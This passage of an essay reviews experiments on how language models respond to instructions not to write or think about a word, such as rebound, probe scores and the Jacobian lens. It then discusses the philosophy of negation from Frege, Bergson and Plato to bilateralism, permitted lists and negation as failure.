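Mann and colleagues also included neutral prompts, which omitted the instruction, and defined a second measure that compares prompts containing the ban with these neutral ones. This second measure would give the total effect of a ban, but the published tables and charts of rebound use the first. Even the second measure would not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it, because the neutral prompts don't contain the word.

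The abstract also says that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but the detailed results don't support this. In eight of the nine models, rebound fell to half its peak by the 23rd percentile of text length. For the longest texts, average rebound is zero by definition.

Five of the models, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, had no instruction tuning. Such a model may repeat "sheep" simply because texts that mention sheep once often mention them again. This can't explain the result for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was instruction-tuned. But gpt-oss-20b, also instruction-tuned, showed little or no rebound.

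Switching off attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct showed that 26.7% of them made the forbidden word more likely, 29.7% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. The experiment didn't include a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it, so it isn't clear whether the heads that made the word more likely respond to bans or to any recently mentioned word.

### Adding a prompt that names the word

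*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) included prompts that name a concept without forbidding it. The study combined 17 concepts with 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Each task came in five versions: no added instruction, a request to include the concept, a ban that named it, a ban that described it without naming it, and a ban on something unrelated.

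To measure whether a concept was active, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe computes

σ(w·h + b),

where h is the activity at one layer and training sets w and b. The result is between 0 and 1, and a high score means that the activity resembles what the model produces for sentences about the concept. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B at the positions of words associated with the concept:

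| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forbidden concepts scored far above absent ones and, from layer 8 onwards, slightly below requested ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati say a full equivalent of the human rebound effect would put forbidden concepts above requested ones. They did not find this consistently and describe their result as persistence rather than rebound.

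Much of that persistence may have little to do with how the model processes a ban. The gap between forbidden and absent concepts was already 0.58 at layer 0, which holds the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed them. The probes could detect the concept there because the prompt contained its name.

Forbidden concepts did score well above requested ones in layer 3 at the last token of the prompt, where the scores were 0.67 for forbidden concepts, 0.39 for absent ones and 0.37 for requested ones. The wording of the prompts probably explains this. The example ban ends with "white bear", while the example request ends with "in the description", and an early layer at the end of the prompt would mostly reflect the words just before it.

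The bans that described the concept without naming it avoid the problem of the repeated name. Llama's average score was 0.55 under these bans, 0.14 when the concept was absent, and 0.77 when the prompt requested it. The scores followed the same order for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. But a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still conveys the concept, and no prompt included the description without forbidding it.

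The mention condition is also stronger than a passing mention, because "Include white bear in the description" tells the model to write about the concept. The experiment therefore compares a ban with a request, so it can't show whether a ban leaves a concept more or less active than a passing mention would.

### Did the banned words appear?

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the concept's name appeared in 10.0% of answers when the prompt didn't mention it, 48.3% when the prompt requested it, and 0% when the prompt forbade it. The 0% is probably too low, because they excluded answers that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression. This condition has 375 answers, while the other two conditions above have 408 each. If all 33 missing answers contained the forbidden name, the true rate would be 8.1%, close to the 10.0% for prompts that didn't mention it.

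They also argue that forbidden concepts influence answers that never name them. Answers written under a ban scored 0.012 higher on similarity in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it. The results for unrelated bans weaken this argument. Telling the model not to mention flowers, for example, produced answers more similar to the original concept (0.299) than banning the concept itself did (0.284), so part of the increase may come from adding any ban to the prompt. This comparison isn't decisive, because restoring the excluded answers would probably raise the score for the banned concepts.

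### Likely and unlikely words

Rana's experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether banning a word makes it more likely to appear. It used one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 prompts that call for a particular word, such as "Spill the ___" for "beans". The prompts cover idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal situations. A second model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept the prompt only if the answer matched that word.

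Each prompt had two versions that asked for exactly one English word, and one version also told the model not to use the intended word. Rana measured the intended word's probability without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁), then drew 16 answers per prompt under the ban, 40,000 in total.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
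| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to the individual answers:

P(ban broken) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

For a word with a prior probability of 0.1, the exponent is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and the predicted rate of breaking the ban is about 6%. For a word at 0.9, the exponent is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and the predicted rate is about 39%. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so it predicts averages much better than single cases.

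A rate of 39% is high, but without the ban the model would have given that word 90% of the time. On average the bans worked, although the paper's subtitle asks why negative constraints backfire. Weighting Rana's group averages by the number of prompts gives a mean P₀ of about 49%, while the model broke the ban in about 23% of answers. The comparison is approximate because the sampling method left out the least likely tokens, but the ban seems to have cut use of the word by roughly half. The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues found an even larger drop in the use of words that a model was likely to use.

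However, when a word's probability without the ban (P₀) is below about 6%, the curve predicts that the word appears more often with the ban than without it. This threshold is uncertain because a curve of this shape can't reach zero, but Rana's averages are consistent with the prediction. The ban raised the word's average probability by a little under one percentage point across the 1,004 prompts where it began below 20%, and lowered it by about 56 points across the 903 prompts where it began at 80% or more.

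The small average rise comes from 62 of the 1,004 prompts, in which the model's top answer was the forbidden word and that word's probability had risen by an average of 41 points. In the other 942, the top answer was not the forbidden word, whose probability fell by an average of 2 points.

Those 62 cases are the best evidence of rebound in this experiment, although they may have occurred because the ban named the word, not because it forbade it. The ban contains the word that best completes the prompt, so it supplied the answer if the model couldn't have worked it out otherwise. Testing this would require a third version that mentions the word without forbidding it.

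The results suggest that banning a word is most useful when the model would probably have used it, and brings little benefit and some risk when the model would rarely have used it. This fits the report by Castricato and colleagues that a model with no special training mentioned topics slightly more often when told to avoid them.

### Why the successes matter

To find out what causes failures, Rana classified each prompt as a failure or a success based on the model's top answer under the ban. The ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the 624 failures and 12.8% of the 1,876 successes.

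These figures cover about 170 failures and 240 successes, so the ban raised the word's probability in roughly one prompt in six. The model failed on 41% of those prompts and on 22% of the rest. Failure was therefore more likely when the probability rose, but most failures happened without a rise.

The link also partly results from how Rana defined failure. A word can be the top answer only if its probability under the ban is fairly high, which makes a rise from P₀ to P₁ more likely. When P₀ is below 20%, almost any failure will involve a rise. The count also includes very small rises, which may have the opposite effect because some may be rounding noise. Running the same prompt in different batches changed probabilities by a median of 0.003.

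The paper's first version looked for signs of priming in failures without checking how often they occurred in successes. One proposed sign was that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This happened in 89.6% of failures but also in 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain why the ban fails.

The revision fixed several other errors. The original measure of P₀ had counted some spellings twice and capped the total at 1. Rana had also given the prompts without the chat format the model was trained on, calculated margins of error as if answers to the same prompt were independent, and reused internal states that earlier tests had altered. Rana corrected the code and reran every experiment.

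### Suppression that fails in the last layers

Rana's study of the model's internal activity suggests that most failures come from suppression that is too weak. Among prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80% before the ban was added, the ban lowered that probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model avoided the word and 19 points when it failed to.

Failures and successes looked almost the same without the ban. With it, they separated in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In the final layer, the feed-forward block added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward difference is larger, so the model seems to fail mainly because it keeps promoting the usual answer.

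Rana also copied late-layer activity from the version without the ban into the version with it. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points in successes and lowered it by up to 15 points in failures. The drop suggests that the ban tended to promote the word in the sampled failures, but these weren't typical of all failures. The sample gave equal weight to each band of prior probability, so only a fifth of its failures involved words with a prior probability of 80% or more, compared with 70% of all failures. It therefore overrepresented cases where the ban had raised the word's probability.

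### Telling a model not to think about aquariums

Anthropic's researchers have run experiments in which they tell a model not to think about a concept, rather than not to write about it. The company announced the first of these experiments in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey described it in full in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

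Lindsey told the model to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a word such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. To get a vector for the concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activity for other words. The cosine similarity between this vector and the model's activity during copying measured how strongly the model represented aquariums.

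Every Claude model in the experiment represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the forbidden concept was still more active than unrelated words that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, this activity fell back to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, so the concept had essentially no effect on the output.

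The response depended on more than whether the prompt contained a negation. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, had much the same effect as telling the model to think or not to think about it. Sentences such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "There is such a thing as aquariums" produced much smaller differences or none.

A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *internal state control is a general property of llms*, covers 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it. They represented a forbidden concept about as strongly as unrelated words, though often slightly more strongly. Because even the smallest models showed the difference, the replication suggests a simple explanation, that the instruction may mark some text as worth attending to. Nobody has yet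 confirmed this by tracing the attention heads.

### What forbidding adds to naming

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) added the mention-only prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, a method related to the logit lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average across many texts. When the pattern for "orange" is strong, "orange" appears near the top of the lens's list of tokens, even if the model is writing about a painting.

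They again had models copy a sentence, and compared five kinds of prompt:

- a request to concentrate on a concept;
- a bare mention of it;
- an instruction such as "whatever you do, do not think about X";
- a statement such as "X is irrelevant to this task";
- no mention at all.

In two of the three tasks, thinking of an item in a category and doing arithmetic, simply mentioning the concept put it at the top of the list in most trials. Asking the model to concentrate on the concept raised that rate only slightly, and telling it not to think about the concept produced roughly the same rate as simply mentioning it. Calling the concept irrelevant produced a rate well below that of a simple mention in every model, though still above the rate of almost zero when the prompt didn't mention it. The third task, counting the characters in a line, showed no clear pattern.

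Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these results to people who try not to think of a white bear. The analogy relies on comparing a forbidden concept with one that the prompt never mentions. The mention-only prompts show that naming the concept accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two. Forbidding the concept neither strengthened nor weakened it much, so the results support the claim that a concept persists when forbidden, but not that the words "do not" have a special effect.

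Writing "X is irrelevant" may therefore leave a concept less active than writing "do not think about X". But in the LessWrong replication, which used Lindsey's measure, the same wordings gave no more control than the plain instructions. Neither experiment measured whether the wording changes how often a model writes a forbidden word.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested 40 concepts with prompts that were especially poor at suppressing them. The forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in nearly every trial, yet the model always copied the sentence correctly. In the same trials, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the top five 93% of the time and "damn" 82% of the time. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model detects that it has failed to suppress the thought, but these words could also be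 a response to the ban itself.

An active representation of a concept can also help a model avoid it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a country the sentence was not describing. They then removed the pattern for "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the lens gives readable results.

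The model could still name France when asked for the country, but when it had to name a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. Removing the pattern in later layers made "France" a less likely answer to both questions. The researchers had selected 63 cases in which the model originally answered both questions well, so any disturbance was likely to make its answers somewhat worse. But removing the pattern for another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect, which suggests that the model was using its representation of France to avoid saying "France".

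## Whether excluding a category requires a positive representation of it

When Gurnee and colleagues removed a model's internal pattern for France, the model became worse at avoiding the answer "France". It had been using a positive representation of the excluded country, one that stands for France itself rather than for "anywhere but France". One experiment can't show that every exclusion depends on such a representation, and philosophers have disagreed about the general question since Plato.

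### Four claims

"Excluding X requires a representation of X" can mean at least four things:

- The meaning claim: the meaning of "not X" contains the meaning of X.
- The recognition claim: applying the exclusion requires a way to tell which things are X.
- The activation claim: X must be active in the mind or model that is applying the exclusion.
- The expectation claim: denying X assumes that somebody believed or expected X.

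Someone can understand an exclusion without being able to recognise what it excludes, and can follow it without thinking about the excluded category at the time. A forager told not to pick death caps may understand the ban but be unable to recognise a death cap. A hotel receptionist told not to use the rooms facing the street can take those keys off the board in the morning, then hand out rooms all day without thinking about the street. The sign "No dogs" relies on the meaning of "dog" even if nobody was going to bring one.

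### What "not" needs in order to mean anything

The logician Gottlob Frege gave a classic argument for the meaning claim in *Negation* (1919). By a "thought" he meant what a sentence expresses, which is true or false and which different people can share. In outline:

1. People understand the question "Is 3 greater than 5?" before they answer it, so it expresses a thought even though the answer is no.
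2. Anyone who denies that 3 is greater than 5 needs the same thought, because "I cannot negate what is not there".
3. The thought is complete without negation, but negation isn't complete without a thought.

Frege compared negation to a coat, which can't stand upright unless somebody is wearing it.

Frege asked which of several sentences, including "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives for ever" and "Christ is mortal", express negative thoughts, and he knew of no test that would settle it. "Immortal" has a negative prefix but means living for ever, and "mortal" means not living for ever even though it has no prefix. He did not conclude that affirmative thoughts come before negative ones. On his view, "not X" depends on X, but X need not be positive in any deeper sense.

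A good reply to the meaning claim is that we can often describe the same exclusion without mentioning X. Among playing cards, "not red" and "clubs and spades" pick out the same 26 cards, and a player can use the second description without thinking about colour. The meaning claim is therefore true of the expression "not X", but not of the set of things that remain when X is excluded.

Frege was writing about sentences that are true or false, and an instruction is neither. His argument still applies to the condition for obeying one, since a reply obeys "Do not write in French" exactly when "This reply is in French" is false. It also extends from sentences to categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes an approach by the linguists Keenan and Faltz, who interpret "not" as taking the complement within the relevant set. Working out that complement requires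 knowing what to remove from the set.

### Bergson's two hidden affirmations

The French philosopher Henri Bergson made negation even more dependent on affirmation. In *Creative Evolution* (1911), he considered somebody who looks at a black table and says "This table is not white":

1. The speaker has seen black, and has not seen an absence of white.
2. The sentence therefore doesn't report what the speaker saw. It comments on a different judgement, that the table is white, which somebody has made or might make.
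3. It tells that person to replace the judgement with another, but doesn't specify the replacement.
4. A denial thus contains two affirmations. One is definite (someone might think the table white) and the other is indefinite (the table has some other colour).

Bergson concluded that negation adds no ideas of its own and that a mind that only recorded its experience would never deny anything. His argument combines the meaning claim with the expectation claim, because he thought every denial corrects a real or possible mistake.

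Bergson also gave the example of an intelligent fish that had only ever experienced wetness. Thinking "The ground is dry" requires knowing what dryness is, but the fish could think "The ground is not damp" without any representation of dryness, because it knows what dampness is.

One of Frege's examples in *Negation* counts against the account of "not" as correcting a mistake. A detective can accept the rule that if the accused was not in Berlin at the time of the murder, he is innocent. The detective can accept this without knowing where the accused was, and so without correcting anybody. If the detective then learns that the accused was not in Berlin, it follows that the accused is innocent, but only if "not" means the same in the rule as in what the detective learned. Correcting a mistake is therefore a use of "not" rather than its meaning.

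Bergson could answer that the detective is at least considering the possibility that the accused was in Berlin. That would keep the claim about meaning but give up the claim about expectation, because considering a possibility is much less than expecting it. The idea of a replacement also doesn't fit every denial. When we deny that there is an even prime number greater than 2, nothing takes the place of the missing number.

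### Whether somebody must have expected X

Experiments support a weaker version of the expectation claim. In *The contexts of plausible denial* (1965), the psychologist Peter Wason showed two groups of people displays of seven similar items and one that differed, such as seven red circles and a blue one. The two groups described the displays in different terms, and Wason then timed how quickly they completed statements about the displays.

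People were quicker to complete statements denying that the odd item shared the others' property, such as "Circle 7 is not red", when the description treated that item as an exception. They were no quicker when the description divided the same display into a smaller and a larger class. Wason suggested that this was because the two descriptions encoded the negated property differently. An expectation made the denials easier, but people could also complete them without it.

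The linguist Talmy Givón took a stronger position in *Negation in language* (1975). He argued that a speaker making an affirmative statement assumes only that the hearer doesn't know something, whereas a speaker making a negative one assumes that the hearer is wrong. Speakers use negatives when someone has already raised the affirmative or when they think the hearer believes it. If a man says "My wife is not pregnant" to someone who had no reason to wonder whether she was, the listener will probably look for such a reason.

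Giora (2006), in *Anything negatives can do affirmatives can do just as well*, replied that negatives have uses other than denial and that affirmatives can also deny. For example, "I am his mother" contains no negation but can reject the suggestion that the speaker should play his mother. Giora also cited a study of more than 150 Danish telephone conversations, in which only 8% of negatives expressed disagreement, disconfirmation or rejection.

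The 8% is weaker evidence against Givón than it looks, because a negative can support the listener and still have an affirmative in the background. In one of Giora's examples, a woman who had felt ill at a party says she told her mother that she hadn't drunk too much, and her friend agrees with a long "No". The friend is supporting her, but there is still an affirmative in the background because the mother had raised the possibility that she was drunk.

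Giora's discussion of idioms is harder to answer. "Clarissa didn't lift a finger to help" has no normal affirmative form, so speakers can't be using it to correct the claim that Clarissa lifted a finger. But as Giora notes, the sentence conveys that Clarissa didn't help, which has an affirmative counterpart, "Clarissa helped."

Instructions complicate the matter because they concern what people will do. Giora cites a corpus search in which every imperative with "worry" was negative. People say "Don't worry" because the listener may be worrying, not because somebody has recommended it. Many bans on models similarly address something the model may do, as with the goblins in Codex. But a company could paste its standard ban on legal advice into the prompt for a recipe assistant. The ban would mean the same there, even though nobody expects a recipe assistant to give legal advice. Expectations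 help explain why people state an exclusion, but they aren't needed to understand or apply one.

### Difference and incompatibility

Plato's *Sophist* addresses an older puzzle. The philosopher Parmenides had argued that nobody can think or speak of what is not, since there would be nothing to think or speak of, yet false statements seem to be about what is not. The dialogue's main speaker, a visitor from Elea, answers that "not" indicates difference rather than nothingness. Something that is not large may be small or medium-sized, and things that are not beautiful are as real as those that are.

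Plato's account of negation as difference makes a category's complement as real as the category itself, but describing the complement still requires referring to the category. Calling something "not beautiful", for example, means saying that it differs from what is beautiful. Plato also didn't treat affirmation and negation as fully equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the *Sophist* with the first claim that negative sentences are less specific and less informative than affirmative ones.

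Difference alone is also too weak. The dialogue gives "Theaetetus flies" as a false statement about a man who is talking. Talking is different from flying, but a parrot can do both at once, so Theaetetus could be talking and still be flying. The account has to add either that all his properties differ from flying or that one of them is incompatible with it.

Raphael Demos, a former student of Bertrand Russell, developed the second option in 1917. He argued that people never seem to perceive a purely negative fact, so a positive fact, such as the table being black, must make "The table is not white" true. On his account, the sentence doesn't specify that fact, and means only that some true statement is incompatible with "The table is white".

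Russell objected that defining negation by incompatibility is circular, because two statements are incompatible when they are not both true. A defender of Demos can reply that incompatibility is the more basic notion. A child may learn that a surface being black all over rules out its being white before learning to express this with "not".

Kürbis (2019), in *An Argument for Minimal Logic*, gives a precise version. The negation of A is the minimal statement incompatible with A. "The table is black" and "The table is green" each rule out "The table is white", but each also says more than that. "The table is not white" follows from both and adds nothing further:

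B is incompatible with A exactly when B implies not-A.

Kürbis argues that anyone who explains negation this way must accept minimal logic, which is weaker than classical logic. In minimal logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, and "not not A" doesn't generally imply A.

Robert Brandom explains incompatibility in terms of what speakers are entitled to claim. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, so someone who has said the table is black all over is no longer entitled to say it is white. Brandom therefore treats incompatibility as part of a social practice, whereas Demos looked for it in the relations between statements and facts.

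Logicians have built similar ideas into formal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Negation* discusses systems based on states that may or may not be compatible with one another. In such a system,

state s supports not-A exactly when no state compatible with s supports A.

Applying this rule requires checking for A in every compatible state. If Demos and Brandom are right, incompatibility comes before "not", and affirming X doesn't have to come before denying it. Their definitions still use X, so they don't provide a way to exclude X without it.

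### Rejection as a basic act

Huw Price, Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt also challenged the priority of affirmation by defending bilateralism, which Incurvati and Smith describe as the view that rejecting a statement is as basic as asserting one. A bilateralist explains "not" in terms of rejection, rather than explaining the rejection of "It is raining" as the assertion of "It is not raining".

Frege had argued against treating denial as an act separate from assertion. If it were one, speakers would need assertion, denial, and a word like "not" for if-clauses, in which nobody asserts or denies anything. Otherwise, they need only assertion and "not". A separate act of denial would also complicate his murder example. The detective's rule begins "If the accused was not in Berlin", but denying "The accused was in Berlin" wouldn't be the same as asserting "The accused was not in Berlin", so the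 detective would need a further principle to apply the rule.

Smiley's reply starts from questions. As *Weak Rejection* explains, a speaker can ask "Is it the case that A?" and answer "No!", or ask "Is it the case that not A?" and answer "Yes!". These are different acts, even if the same person would normally be willing to perform both. Bilateralists write + for assertion and − for rejection, and connect the two with rules:

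- from −A, infer +(not A), and the reverse;
- from +A, infer −(not A), and the reverse.

The first line supplies the principle the detective was missing. Rejecting "The accused was in Berlin" leads to asserting "The accused was not in Berlin", and the rule then applies as usual. Frege's remaining objection is that bilateralism uses more basic notions than it needs. Lloyd Humberstone agreed in *The revival of rejective negation* (2000) that Frege's argument doesn't refute bilateralism, although he had other doubts about the view.

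Bilateralists claim that the extra notion solves a problem that Rudolf Carnap raised in 1943. The usual rules of classical logic don't fully fix the meaning of "not", because they allow an interpretation on which a statement and its negation are both false. Rules for rejection can exclude that interpretation, but they don't settle every dispute about negation. Intuitionist logicians won't infer A from the rejection of "not A", and *Bilateralist Detours* (Kürbis, 2017) shows that they can have a well-behaved bilateral system of their own.

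Dialetheists need rejection for a more practical reason. They believe that a few contradictions are true, so they may accept both A and "not A". *A Paradox of Rejection* points out that accepting "not A" is then not enough to disagree with someone who accepts A, so a dialetheist who disagrees has to reject A.

The gap between rejecting a statement and asserting its negation also helps to explain the false endorsements in Elkins and Chun's audits.

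Bilateralism treats rejection as independent of assertion, but rejecting something still requires understanding its content. A person who answers "No!" to "Is the reply in French?" has to understand the question, which includes the concept of French.

### Animals and contraries

José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Thinking without Words* that animals without language could reason with pairs of contrary concepts, such as presence and absence, instead of a "not" that applies to whole sentences. For example, an animal might learn that gazelles are absent when a lion is at the waterhole. If it sees that the gazelles are present, it can conclude that the lion is absent. Someone reasoning with "not" would reach the same conclusion, but each of the animal's thoughts is affirmative.

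According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Negation*, some studies suggest that apes and even non-primates can learn signals for refusal and absence, but they don't seem to learn to deny that a statement is true.

The main difficulty for Bermúdez's proposal is that an animal can use presence and absence only if it treats them as excluding each other, which may already be a simple form of negation. Two contraries can also both be false. A place may be neither safe nor dangerous, so an animal that finds it isn't dangerous can't conclude that it is safe. And most categories have no contrary at all. For example, no single quality is shared by everything that isn't a lion.

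Thinking "the lion is absent" still involves representing a lion. An animal that drinks only water with a familiar smell is a better candidate for excluding a category without representing it. The animal avoids most poisoned water without a concept of poison, because it responds to the smell of acceptable water.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

A computer program can keep French out of a text without representing French. If it checks each word against a list of permitted English words, French words get through only if they are on that list. A program that bans French directly needs some way to detect it, such as a list of French words, typical letter patterns or a trained classifier.

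The two methods make different mistakes. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 20,000 of them French. One program permits 30,000 English words, and the other has a French detector that is right 99% of the time for both kinds of word:

| Method | French words let through | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | 0 | 50,000 |
| French detector | 200 | 800 |

The permitted list excludes all French but blocks 62.5% of the words that the rule allows. It also blocks any unfamiliar word, such as new slang, which a list of banned words would let through.

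A longer permitted list would block fewer words by mistake. If it contained all 80,000 words that aren't French, the program could also identify French, because any word in the vocabulary but not on the list would be French. The same holds for any category X within a domain D. For every x in D,

x belongs to X exactly when x does not belong to D \ X.

A system that excludes X and never blocks anything else can therefore recognise X, at least by elimination. A cautious system, which also blocks some things that aren't X, may exclude X without being able to recognise it. Even when exclusion is exact, recognising X by elimination doesn't require a positive representation of it, since no part of the list of 80,000 words stands for French.

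Lists of words are also a poor match for a category such as French, because whether a text is French depends on more than its individual words. "Danger" and "public" are both English words, but "danger public" is a French phrase for a menace to society. A list of permitted English words would have to omit one of them to block the phrase.

Whoever compiles the list of permitted words may need to recognise French even though the program doesn't. A list taken from an old English spelling book might exclude nearly all French without anyone intending it, but if the aim is to exclude French, somebody usually has to check the list for French words. With permitted lists, the designer often has to recognise the excluded category so that the system doesn't need to. For example, a developer who wants to give an agent no tool that can send money has to recognise which tools can.

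### Conforming and following

A system conforms to an exclusion if its output contains nothing excluded. It follows the exclusion if it leaves those things out because of the instruction, and would leave out something else if the instruction changed. The spelling-book program conforms to "no French" but doesn't follow it, because the program would behave the same way if its user changed the rule to "no German".

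The output alone may not reveal the difference. A filter that has blocked every French sentence so far may be detecting French, or it may be rejecting any text with accented letters. To tell these apart, a tester would need French without accents, such as "Il fait beau", and accented text in other languages, such as the Spanish "mañana". More generally, any finite run of behaviour fits more than one rule, a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous.

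The best argument that excluding X depends on information about X is that a model can follow the instruction "do not mention X" for whatever X the user picks. Such a model has to respond differently to different choices of X, so some information about X must affect its output. A fixed list of permitted words can't produce this behavior because it stays the same whatever X is.

However, that information might represent the alternatives to X rather than X itself. The receptionist follows the instruction about rooms facing the street by turning it into a set of permitted keys. If the guests' preferences change, the receptionist has to consult the instruction again, but doesn't need to consider the street when handing out each key.

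### Exclusions that nobody can fully check

Sometimes a program can confirm that things belong to a category but has no general way to confirm that they don't. Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Do not write a program that deletes the log file." Consider programs that receive no outside input and can use unlimited time and memory. A computer can list all the programs that delete the file by testing them in a simulation:

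1. Run the first program for one step.
2. Run the first two programs for two steps, then the first three for three steps, and so on.
3. Whenever a program deletes the file, add it to the list.

Every program that deletes the file will eventually appear, but a program that hasn't appeared after a million steps may still delete the file at the next step.

If another procedure could list every program that never deletes the file, one could check any program by running both procedures and waiting for it to appear on one of the lists, as it eventually would. This is impossible because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Adding a command that deletes the log file to the end of any program that leaves the file alone creates a new program that deletes it exactly when the original stops, so a method for checking deletion would also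 solve Turing's problem.

A set is decidable if some procedure can always determine, in a finite time, whether something belongs to it. For some categories, neither the category nor its complement is decidable, but a procedure can list every member of the category. No procedure can list every member of the complement, so even a perfect positive representation of X doesn't guarantee that a system can apply "not X".

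A list of permitted commands still works for a ban on deleting files. If no command on the list can delete files, any program the agent writes using only those commands will comply, and a computer can easily check that it uses no others. The check also rejects some harmless programs, such as those containing a delete command that never runs.

This limit doesn't affect most everyday exclusions. A zoologist can decide whether an animal is a mammal in a finite number of steps. For such categories, vague boundaries and missing information are more common obstacles.

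### Treating missing facts as false

Database and logic programs often handle missing information with a method called negation as failure. The program accepts "not A" if it tries every available way to prove A and fails. Suppose a database states that the Bellevue has a pool and contains nothing about a pool at the Astoria. When asked whether the Astoria has no pool, the program looks for a fact or rule implying that the Astoria has one, finds none and answers yes.

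This relies on the closed-world assumption, that every relevant truth is in the database or follows from it. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's list of its own flights but risky for hotel facilities, because somebody may have forgotten to enter the Astoria's pool. If they add it later, the program will withdraw its earlier conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic new premises never invalidate a conclusion that already followed. The method also needs the search to end, because the program can't report a failure until it has finished looking for a proof.

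In Prolog, a logic programming language, the order of the conditions matters too. If a user asks for a hotel H and then requires that H has no pool, the program goes through the hotels and keeps those for which it can't find a pool. If the user puts the "no pool" condition first, H doesn't yet refer to any hotel, so the program tests whether it can find any pool. It finds the Bellevue's, so the condition fails and the program returns no hotels. To exclude a category this way, the program first needs a set of candidates to exclude it from.

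Negation as failure is close to Bergson's picture, in which experience records only what exists. The database contains only positive facts about pools, and the program infers every "no pool" from them. A system can therefore handle exclusion using only positive representations of X, provided they are complete, but this doesn't show that every system has to.

### The shape of what remains

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces suggests why a positive representation of X is often convenient. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature, size or hue, and proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions. A region C is convex if everything between any two of its points also lies in it:

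if x and y are in C, then tx + (1 − t)y is in C for every t from 0 to 1.

Suppose "warm" covers temperatures from 20 to 30°C. Any temperature between two warm ones is also warm, so the region is convex. "Not warm" includes 10°C and 40°C, but the temperature halfway between them, 25°C, is warm, so "not warm" has two separate parts and isn't convex.

A category and its complement are both convex only if the boundary between them is flat and extends across the whole space. If "hot" means above 30°C, for example, both "hot" and "not hot" are convex. A category with limits in every direction, as "mammal" presumably has, is surrounded by its complement, so the complement is not convex.

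Many convex concepts have a typical example near the middle, and Gärdenfors shows how assigning each thing to its nearest typical example divides a space into convex regions. When the complement of a concept surrounds it, the complement has no typical example at its centre. For example, the average of all the temperatures that aren't warm could itself be warm. This fits the suggestion by Mayo, Schul and Burnstein that "not guilty" is easier to store as a single idea than "not Spanish".

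A system can describe the complement of X concisely by using a representation of X. If p is a typical example of X and everything within a distance r of it counts as X, then "not X" is everything further than r from p. Without X, the system would have to list the regions that remain, such as birds, fish and insects. A representation of X therefore shortens the description, but the geometry doesn't make one necessary. The idea that concepts are convex is also a hypothesis about human concepts, and language models may not arrange theirs in the same way.

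### What model internals could show

Measurements inside models can test the activation claim more directly than the other claims. The philosophical arguments give it little support. Frege separated thoughts from what happens in a thinker's mind, so his argument concerns what "not X" means, not what anyone has in mind at a given time. Bergson did make a psychological claim, that to think of something as non-existent is "first to think the object". But even if he was right about the moment when someone first considers an exclusion, the receptionist can later apply it without thinking of what it excludes.

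Finding a representation of X active after a ban on X isn't enough to support the claim that excluding X requires representing it, because the ban names X and models represent most of what they have just read. Removing the representation, as Gurnee and colleagues did with France, is a better test of whether the model was using it. Researchers could also let a model turn a ban into a list of permitted options, delete the ban, and then ask the model to choose from the list. If it chose correctly with no sign of X in its activity, X didn't need to be active for that step. One clear case like this would refute the claim that X must always be active, which can't be proved by finding X active in any number of models.

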